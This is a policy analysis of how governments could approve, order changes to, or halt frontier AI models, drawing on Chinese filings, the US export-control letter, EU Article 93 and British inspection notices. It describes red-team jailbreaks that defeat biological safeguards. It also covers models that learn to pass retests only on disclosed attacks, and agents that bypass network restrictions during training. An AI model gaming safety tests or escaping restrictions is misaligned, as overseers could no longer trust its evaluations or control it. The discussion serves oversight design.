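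Drug regulators approve a drug for a stated use by weighing benefit against risk for particular patients. This approach works poorly for a general-purpose model, which has no particular users. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying each deployment separately, based on the model, its data and tools, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. The authority could approve, approve with conditions or refuse, and certificates would expire. The proposal comes from one engineer and is untested. It might work for a hospital system, but one popular model may be used in thousands of products, and no authority could examine them all before launch.

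Aviation suggests a better method, which is to approve a design against a list of hazards. For an airliner, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure by calculation. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An AI authority could similarly approve a model against a few hazards, such as serious help with biological weapons, and ignore its thousands of harmless uses. But it could not borrow the arithmetic. Two safeguards trained on similar data may miss the same attack, so multiplying their failure rates would make the model look far safer than it is. (The software on the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor at a time, so it lacked even the independence that the method requires.)

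Updates are the hardest part of requiring approval, because developers constantly change their models, classifiers and instructions. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent within a business day. If every change had needed approval, customers would have remained exposed while officials considered the repair. A law could adopt the exception for drug warnings, letting developers tighten safeguards at once and report the change afterwards. It could require fresh approval for a new training run, a new tool such as unrestricted internet access, or the removal of a safeguard.

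Medical device law offers a way to handle changes made after approval. Since 2022 the FDA has had statutory power to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer of a diagnostic program can retrain it within agreed limits without applying again. An AI developer could likewise agree with the regulator on tests to run after each update and on which results would trigger a new review.

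The authority should compare each update with the last version that it fully reviewed. A rule might require a new review only when an update raises a model's success rate on a dangerous task by more than five percentage points. If officials compared each version only with the one before it, ten updates that each added three points would raise the rate by 30 points without triggering a review. The 737's fifty years of amendments show the danger of that practice. The authority would also have to check that customers get the version it approved.

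### China's filing system

China has the largest working example of control before release. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, traces the country's filing rules from recommendation algorithms in March 2022 to synthetic text, voices and images in January 2023 and generative AI in August 2023. Companies must assess the security of their own service and file it with the authorities if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise society, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In practice that covers most public chatbots. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

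This is legally a filing, but it works much like an approval, because a public service that needs one can't lawfully launch without it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. Press reports that year described officials testing models with batches of their own questions, and companies failing without learning exactly why.

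The authorities had completed 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 at the end of 2025. The rate rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The notice doesn't include refusals or waiting times, so we can't tell from it how many services the system delayed or kept off the market.

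China examines a model only once, which partly explains the pace. An app that simply calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with a local office, and 955 apps had registered this way by the end of October. Each app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A country that introduced pre-approval for frontier models could copy this division of work.

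Most updates to commercial chatbots probably go through without a new review. The Cyberspace Administration recorded only one amended filing in September and October, and chatbots change much more often than that. The standard's 31 risks also mainly concern what a service writes, especially political content, so a successful filing is weak evidence about whether a model could escape its operators' control or help with a cyber attack.

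### India's advisory of March 2024

India tried something like pre-approval for two weeks. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms had 15 days to report on what they had done. The advisory did not define an under-tested model or set out a procedure for deciding applications, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty.

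Founders and investors objected, and within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a request to label unreliable output. India never ran a review under the original advisory, so the episode gives little evidence about whether pre-approval can work. It does show that a permission rule needs a statutory basis, a threshold and a procedure before it starts.

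### The American offer of 30 days' early access

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners".

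The government gets access to a model for at most 30 days. Trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model before the public does, so the government's access could end well before a public launch. Press accounts such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the 30 days simply as coming before release. The order sets no deadline for an official decision because officials have no say over release. Section 3(c) expressly denies any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

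The President probably could not have gone further without Congress. An article on Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create such a requirement without statutory authority. American courts are also very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, and they haven't settled how far the constitutional protection of speech applies to AI models.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest (Perez 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto pre-approval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in August.

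They are right about the pressure on developers, but licensing gives applicants more certainty than this system does. A drug company knows what to file, how long the assessment should take and how to challenge a refusal. The White House finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The order also gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so it gives a developer that hands over a model no legal claim to an answer on day 30.

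A government can publish its thresholds for control while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules long published the encryption key lengths that triggered control, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A published threshold would also partly address a concern raised in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that reviews based on classified benchmarks could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage.

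A voluntary scheme can also miss models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. Congress could still build on the order later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that a government test able to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold lays the groundwork for a mandatory regime.

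In December the administration was still relying on companies' agreement. Companies that had signed the White House accord set deadlines for their commitments, with the auditor due by 31 December and minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The improvement notice as a change order

British factory inspectors have ordered changes at workplaces for half a century under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. An inspector who believes an employer is breaking a safety law can serve an improvement notice, which requires the employer to fix the problem by a deadline. The inspector doesn't have to wait for an accident or go to court first. If there is a pressing danger of serious injury, the inspector can instead serve a prohibition notice, which halts the activity.

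Suppose that Parliament adapted the improvement notice for AI, and that testers defeated a model's safeguards against biological misuse in six hours.

| Part of the notice | Under the 1974 Act | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The inspector names the legal provision and gives reasons | A duty to take reasonably practicable steps against serious misuse, with the testers' record of the attack |
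| Remedy | The inspector may direct specific measures or offer a choice | The developer chooses the method but must reach a stated test result |
| Deadline | No earlier than the end of the 21 days allowed for an appeal | 21 days for the full repair, with temporary limits on biology questions within 24 hours |
| Appeal | A tribunal can cancel, confirm or modify the notice, which has no effect in the meantime | A tribunal with technical assessors, which can keep the temporary limits in force |

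No British statute requires a frontier model to resist misuse, so an inspector couldn't allege a breach today. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 offers a useful way to frame such a duty. It requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable", and in a prosecution the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under a similar duty for AI, officials would have to show that the safeguards failed, and the developer would have to show that no reasonable measure would have made them stronger.

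Without the temporary limits in the table, the 1974 timetable is too slow for software. A faulty machine guard endangers a few workers during a three-week wait, but anyone who learns a universal jailbreak can use it on a public model from anywhere. If the tribunal later cancelled the notice, the developer would already have borne the burden of the limits, so Parliament might reasonably confine them to the dangerous functions.

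The EU can already order changes to general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that fails to do so. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make legally binding any promises the developer offers there. This gives the developer a large part in designing the remedy, which is sensible because it knows the model best, but the Commission needs enough technical skill to recognise a weak offer.

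### Who decides that a model is fixed

MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted any British AI bill to settle who decides what "safe AI" means. An order to change a system raises the same issue on a smaller scale, because someone has to judge whether the change fixed the problem.

The Fable episode shows what can happen without a stated standard. According to Perez, officials cited a demonstrated method of getting around the safeguards but didn't disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. It then trained a classifier to block the method, and the models returned in stages, with Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July. The government may have had other, secret tests, but on the public record the classifier addressed one attack, and outsiders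 couldn't tell how well it would resist others.

Developers are tempted to repair only what the inspector found. Volkswagen went further, fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. European regulators responded by adding tests on ordinary roads. An AI developer could train a model to pass the test without intending to cheat, by adding the testers' successful attacks to the training data. The model would then refuse those attacks and perhaps little else.

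Testers can guard against this by withholding some attacks. If they find 40 ways through the safeguards, they can give the developer 20 and keep 20 for the retest. A repaired model that blocks all 20 disclosed attacks but only eight of the 20 withheld has mostly learned the examples. The developer will fairly object that it can't repair a weakness it hasn't seen, so the authority could disclose the remaining attacks after the retest and find new ones for the next round. Testers should also check that the model still answers legitimate questions, as the Chinese standard required, because a model that refused all biology questions would pass any test of its biology safeguards but be useless to a hospital.

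The notice could set a standard based on the effort an attack requires. For example, it could require that skilled testers need at least 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, testers who work for *T* hours without finding any can be 95 percent confident that the average is at least *T* / 3. They would therefore need to work 600 hours without finding one, which would take ten people working full time a week and a half. Real attackers learn as they go, so the result would be approximate, but both sides would have a number to argue about before a tribunal. The inspector could also set a realistic deadline, since the retest alone would take half of a 21-day period.

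The authority would have to raise the number as attackers improved, and publish each change in advance so that developers could plan for it. A developer that missed the deadline would commit an offence, but its model would stay on sale while prosecutors prepared their case.

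## Stop orders: halting release, use or training

A stop order is a binding instruction to halt the release, use or training of an AI system before the question of guilt is settled. Hardly any law gives a public authority this power over a general-purpose model, although officials in Rome and Washington have halted AI services under laws written for other purposes.

### The parts of a stop order

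An order has to specify what must stop, and there are at least five possibilities. Halting a *release* is usually the least disruptive, because nobody depends on the model yet. Halting *public use* takes a service away from customers. Halting *internal deployment* would cover the London company's coding model. Halting *training* keeps a model from becoming more capable. A ban on *copying the weights* lets a model keep running but stops the developer from publishing it, selling it or moving it to another data centre.

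AI agents complicate stop orders because an agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that passes the model's instructions to other software. Different companies may run the two. Perez identifies six places to intervene, from the model down to the chips and electricity supply, and notes that a halt at one may leave the others running. If a developer switches off the model, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received, and a stop order cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

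The other parts of an order are its trigger (the event or danger that allows an official to act), its standard of proof (how sure the official must be), its duration, the appeal, and the penalty for disobeying. The table compares a British notice, the EU's power over models, the American letter that halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the AI Kill Switch bill.

| | British prohibition notice | EU AI Act, Article 93 | US Commerce letter, June 2026 | AI Kill Switch bill |
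|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it halts | A dangerous work activity | Supply of a model in the EU | Access by foreign nationals without a licence | A model's output, access to it, or the whole system |
| Trigger and proof | An inspector's opinion that there is a risk of serious personal injury | The Commission finds a halt "necessary and appropriate" | National security; the letter gave no reason | A defined incident that has already happened |
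| Duration | Until someone removes the danger | No limit stated | "Until further notice" | No limit stated |
| Appeal | Tribunal, within 21 days | EU General Court | The statute excludes ordinary judicial review | Reconsideration within days, then a federal appeals court |
| Does an appeal suspend it? | Only if the tribunal says so | Only if a judge says so | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 20 years in prison, plus fines | $20 million a day |

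The Kill Switch bill has the narrowest trigger because the Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after an incident. A test showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen would not be enough. The British notice and Article 93 let officials act before anyone is hurt.

None of the three newer measures has an expiry date, which can be reasonable if the order specifies what must change. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect, days after the second crash and before investigators had established the cause. The aircraft returned to service 20 months later, once the regulator had specified the repairs required on each one. The letter about Fable 5 gave Anthropic neither an expiry date nor a list of faults to repair.

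### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. They included statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks, from places including the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Perez asked whether each one let a public authority order a halt, made a private party carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to stop. Only seven did any of these with binding force.

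Six of the seven instruments give officials some power to order a halt. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law lets officials require a company to suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. The seventh instrument, a Californian one on labelling AI-generated content, requires a provider to cancel the licence of a customer that has disabled the labelling, but the system continues to run for everyone else.

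Only Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model itself. The other six halt a system or service built on such a model, so a developer could comply and keep supplying the same model to other businesses.

The figure of seven in forty understates the legal powers that exist. The forty include voluntary standards and company policies, which have no legal force. They also leave out general laws on data protection and export control, which officials used for the orders against ChatGPT and Fable 5. There is still a gap, because an official who relies on a general law has to find a privacy breach or an export before acting on a safety problem.

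Perez also studied what happens when AI causes harm, using 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Two language models from rival companies classified each case separately, and Perez settled their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. In 972 of the 1,213 relevant incidents, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew the product in 76 of the other cases, officials intervened in 58 and courts in 41. Cloud providers and platforms cut off the system in 34, and a built-in technical stop worked in 32.

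Among cases where a stop had been possible but nobody could bring it about, the missing element was legal in 506 and technical in 126. These figures are weaker evidence for new powers than they appear, because most of the cases involved things like deepfakes and biased scoring, and Perez's coding rules treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Among the cases involving autonomous agents, 30 had technical gaps and five had legal ones. The sample of agents is small and the coders found autonomy hard to classify. Still, a legislature that gives an authority power to halt agents should also make developers maintain a working way to halt them.

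### Articles 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93, the Commission "may request" action from a developer where necessary and appropriate. It can ask the developer to (a) take measures to comply with the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and the like, (b) fix a model after a worrying evaluation, or (c) restrict the model's supply on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

Although it is called a request, compliance is mandatory. Article 101(1)(c) lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure under Article 93.

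The Act requires "serious and substantiated concern" for a repair under point (b) but sets no such condition for a withdrawal under point (c). Read literally, it would let the Commission withdraw a model on weaker evidence than a repair requires. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and withdrawal is harsher than repair. Until a case arises, neither the Commission nor providers will know how much evidence a withdrawal requires.

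The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but has no separate definitions for models. Recalling a system can mean taking it out of service or disabling its use. Recall of a model should therefore cover customers who already have access as well as new sales. Point (c) is much harder to apply to a model that the developer has never supplied to anyone, because training and purely internal use do not fit the words "making available on the market".

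The developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before a decision, under a market surveillance rule that the Act extends to model developers, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The measure stays in force during the challenge, but a judge can suspend it if the developer shows a plausible case and a risk of serious harm that money could not put right later.

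The fine for defying the Commission is the weak part of this power. The maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If the disputed model earned €100 million a week in Europe, the developer could earn that much by defying the Commission for 12 weeks. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, mentions "periodic penalty" payments when it explains how to set the amount, but the clause that grants the power refers only to fines. The article provides for no prison sentence. But a large company would also have to consider its other business with European governments, and few would want to be known for refusing a recall.

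### The British prohibition notice

An inspector can serve a prohibition notice under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work Act if they believe that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. Unlike an improvement notice, a prohibition notice does not require a breach of the law. The inspector must describe the danger in the notice and can order the activity to stop until someone has dealt with it. The notice takes effect immediately if the inspector specifies this in it.

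The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal within 21 days, but the notice remains in force unless the tribunal suspends it. Anyone who ignores it commits an offence, and prosecutors can also charge a director who agreed to the breach or caused it by neglect.

In 2018 the Supreme Court held that a tribunal can cancel a prohibition notice on the basis of evidence obtained after it was issued, even if the inspector's opinion was reasonable at the time. An inspector had visited a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea in 2013, thought that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck dangerous, and prohibited their use. Chevron then had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. Under the same rule, an AI developer could have a stop order cancelled if later tests showed that the model was safe.

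The notice would need two changes to suit AI. Its trigger covers physical and mental injury, and would need to extend to harms such as a cyber attack that empties bank accounts. The notice should also include enough of the test record for the developer to repeat the tests, because both sides can dispute test evidence about a model, whereas an inspector can judge a corroded stairway by looking at it.

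### British powers that already exist

Several British authorities could already halt an AI service, although Parliament gave none of them the power for this purpose.

| Who | What they could halt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | A service's use of personal data, with 24 hours' notice in urgent cases | Needs a breach of data protection law |
| Ofcom | Access to an online service, by asking a court to order internet providers or app stores to block it | Covers user-to-user and search services; a plain chatbot may fall outside |
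| Medicines regulator | Supply of software that counts as a medical device | Does not cover the general-purpose model underneath |
| Financial Conduct Authority | A regulated activity by a financial firm | Binds the firm, not the AI developer |
| Factory inspectors | Work that risks serious injury | Personal injury only; untried on AI models |
| Ministers, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Almost any activity, in an emergency | Lapses after 30 days; Parliament must approve it within seven |

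The Information Commissioner's power is the most useful, because a public chatbot can hardly operate without processing personal data. In February 2024 the Commissioner used this power to order Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. In October 2023 it had warned that it might make Snap, the company behind Snapchat, suspend its chatbot, My AI, over a poor risk assessment, but it closed the case in May 2024 after Snap redid the assessment.

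Emergency regulations come closest to a general stop power. They require an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be too weak or too slow to deal with it. Ministers didn't make any even during the Covid-19 pandemic, preferring new legislation, and would be even less likely to do so over a disputed test result.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

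On 30 March 2023 the head of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Citing EU data protection law, the regulator said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, lacked a legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

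The order required OpenAI to reply within 20 days. On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to their data being used for training, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to return on 28 April. The investigation continued for another 20 months and ended with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

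The list of conditions probably kept the suspension to four weeks. The order also disrupted the work of people who had no part in the dispute. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared thousands of programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days. It then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks. So the order probably prevented less data processing than it appeared to.

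The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, but with less success. In late January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, two days after announcing its questions, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect and no end date. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but some people could still reach the website, and anyone could download the model's open weights. DeepSeek did not negotiate a return in the next few months, as OpenAI had.

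In South Korea, the privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in mid-February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. The company conceded more in response to this milder measure than to the Italian one.

All these cases concerned privacy. Data protection law gave the Garante a quick way to halt a chatbot, but it would not have helped against a model that handles personal data lawfully and assists with cyber attacks.

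### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department imposed this halt by letter. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, describes the letter Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic's chief executive on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

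Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government's letter ordering a partial halt arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no practical way to comply with the partial halt because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone that night. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

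Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, although Perez describes the letter as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. The letter cited a regulation on exports that serve military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, and a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, and which takes effect without the usual public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

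It is doubtful that these provisions justified the order. The military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's staff. The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export, although users receive only answers, never the weights. *Harvard Law Review* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology, since the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best argument is that a rival can question a model millions of times and train a copy on the answers.

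No court had decided the point when the dispute ended. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the general statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

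The government's factual reason remains unproven. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's guardrails that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, who sets out both accounts, judged the facts murky, and neither side has published evidence that would settle them.

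The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objected that export controls need a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a numbered shipment, which software lacks. In this case the government found a chokepoint because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The objection would apply fully to a model whose weights anyone could download.

### When a stop is worth its cost

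A simple test for a stop order is whether the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the delay. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a dangerous fault, *H* the harm it does each week if it has one, *s* the share of that harm the order would actually prevent, and *C* the weekly cost of the halt to the developer and its customers. The authority should stop the model when

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

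Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty model would do £200 million of harm a week, and that a stop order would prevent all of it but cost £30 million a week. The authority should stop the model if the chance of a fault exceeds 30 / 200, or 15 percent. If officials put the chance at 10 percent and a repair would take 26 weeks, a 26-week order would be a mistake, because it would cost £780 million and prevent an expected £520 million of harm.

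A one-week order gives testers time to test the model. In this example, their test catches 80 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. The authority renews the order for the remaining 25 weeks if the model fails, and lifts it if the model passes.

| Decision | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on sale | £0 | £0 | £0 |
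| Stop it for 26 weeks | £520m | £780m | −£260m |
| Stop it for one week, test, renew only if it fails | £420m | £157.5m | +£262.5m |
| Test it while on sale, stop it only if it fails | £400m | £127.5m | +£272.5m |

The short order changes the answer because the authority imposes a long halt only when it has good reason to expect a fault. But most of the benefit comes from the test. Testing while the model remains on sale does slightly better, because at a 10 percent chance of a fault the first week's halt costs £10 million more than it is expected to save.

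An immediate stop is therefore justified only in some cases. If attackers rushing to use the fault before a repair would double the damage in its first week, the expected harm that week rises to £40 million and the authority should halt the model first. It should also do so if the developer won't cooperate with testers while sales continue, or if the harm would be irreversible, as with the publication of weights.

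The calculation also shows how much the standard of proof matters. A model that fails the test has about a 47 percent chance (8 in 17) of being faulty, because many of the models that fail are sound. At that probability, renewing the order prevents an average of £94 million of harm a week at a cost of £30 million. But officials would have to lift the order if the law required them to show that a fault was more likely than not. A standard such as "reasonable grounds to believe" that there is a serious risk would avoid this, as the inspector's test in the 1974 Act does.

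Officials could abuse the same reasoning. If they claim that a fault would cause £10 billion of harm a week, the threshold falls to 0.3 percent, and they could stop almost any model on a guess. Nobody can estimate *p* or *H* for a frontier model with much confidence. The law should therefore require specific evidence about the particular model, such as a repeatable test result or a recorded incident, before officials weigh the size of the possible harm.

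Some laws already allow short stop orders. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator halt pollution by its own order for up to 60 days when it isn't practical to go to court first. Perez proposes a similar power for AI. Officials would have to give reasons for an order and specify what must happen before the system can resume. The order would expire after a short period unless they justified it again. Renewal could become a formality. Requiring new evidence for each renewal, and a judge's approval for any order lasting more than a few weeks, would make that less likely.

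### Released open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order against the developer does very little. The company can take down its own copy, and officials could ask large hosting sites to do the same, but thousands of people may already have downloaded the weights. Perez found no instrument addressed to the sites that distribute models. If an order prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold in the illustration would rise from 15 to 150 percent, so no evidence could justify the order.

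American regulators have forced companies to destroy models, but only when the companies held the copies themselves. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the face recognition software it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had 90 days to comply and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The Commission relied on that statement, because a copy of a model is easy to hide.

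For open models, the useful stop order is a temporary ban on publishing the weights. The authority must issue the order before release, so it needs to know that a release is coming. A duty to notify the authority would give it that information without requiring developers to get approval. After publication, officials do better to warn potential victims and act against particular services that use the model for harm.

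### A training run in progress

A halt to training destroys little work, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model as it stands, and can restart from the latest one. The main cost is idle equipment. A run that uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day, so a two-week pause would waste about $67 million if the developer could not use the chips for other work. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 suggests that a large company can bear such a cost.

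Justifying an order to halt training is harder. A half-trained model has no users, so the danger must come from what it might do inside the company, from theft, or from what it will be able to do when training ends. Officials can examine a checkpoint to test what the model might do inside the company, but they can only forecast its final abilities, and forecasts are weaker evidence than tests. An order to halt training should therefore rest on something that has already happened in the run, such as an agent bypassing its network restrictions, and should last only until the developer has fixed the problem.

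California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as the finished model and every version under their control. The Kill Switch bill lists four measures, none of which expressly concerns training, but it does require developers to preserve the weights and records when an order takes effect. Without that rule, a company could delete the checkpoint that showed what had gone wrong.

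### A model that hospitals rely on

An abrupt stop can itself hurt people. In July 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the engine down, as railway instructions required. This was the right response to the fire, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes and nobody had properly secured the train. It rolled seven miles downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

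Halting a model used in hospitals creates a similar problem if doctors depend on it to sort urgent scans from routine ones. Senate Bill 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch bill lists moving to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures officials should consider. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could still switch to its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

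A staged order would reduce the risk. It could stop new accounts and switch off the dangerous functions on the first day, then end general public use on the second. Hospitals on a published list would keep access to only the functions they need for perhaps two weeks, while they change to another system. Attackers who steal a hospital's password could exploit this exemption, which is a reason to keep it narrow. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI. That would cost money every year, but it would also protect patients when a model fails on its own.

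### A wrongful stop

Some orders will be mistakes. In the illustration, an authority that issued ten one-week orders would stop about nine sound models, at a cost of £270 million, to catch one faulty one. The policy would still be worth having, but the developers of the nine could fairly ask who should pay.

British courts don't usually award damages just because an official decision was unlawful. The claimant has to prove something more, such as bad faith or a breach of human rights. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 has an exception that could serve as a model. An authority can suspend the sale of goods for up to six months if it reasonably suspects that they break a safety rule. If the goods turn out to comply, it must compensate the owner, unless the owner's neglect led to the suspension.

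Applying the same rule to AI would be expensive. If the developer and its customers recovered the full £30 million in the illustration, one mistaken week would use up nearly half of AISI's annual £66 million. An authority that had to pay from its own funds would soon stop issuing orders, even justified ones. The Treasury could pay compensation instead, up to a cap, and only where officials lacked reasonable grounds on the evidence they had at the time. A developer in Chevron's position would then have its notice cancelled but receive no money. That is hard on the developer, but it lets officials act on reasonable suspicion.

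Companies elsewhere are also unlikely to recover their losses. The EU wrongly blocked the French company Schneider Electric's takeover of its rival Legrand in 2001. Schneider won in court the next year and claimed more than €1 billion, but in 2009 the Court of Justice allowed it only some of the costs of the second merger review. In the United States, the government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. A judge suspended the ban because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government replaced it with another that had the same effect, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A stop order based on evidence about a single AI model, with an early expiry date, would give a judge less reason to object and reduce the developer's losses.

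## Whether the tester should also be the regulator

An Act that creates notices and stop orders has to name the body that issues them. Parliament could give the powers to AISI, create a separate regulator that acts on AISI's evidence, or leave enforcement to existing regulators, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, with AISI advising them.

Suppose again that testers defeat a model's biological safeguards in six hours. If AISI held the powers, the team that ran the test could draft the notice that afternoon. A separate regulator would receive the test record, question it and hear from the developer before deciding. If existing regulators enforced the rules, officials would first have to work out which of them was responsible, and there might be no regulator responsible for a general-purpose model on public sale.

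| | AISI holds the powers | A new regulator acts on AISI's evidence | Existing regulators act with AISI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Developers talk to an enforcer every time | Depends on what AISI has to pass on | Developers can be open with AISI, more guarded with the regulators |
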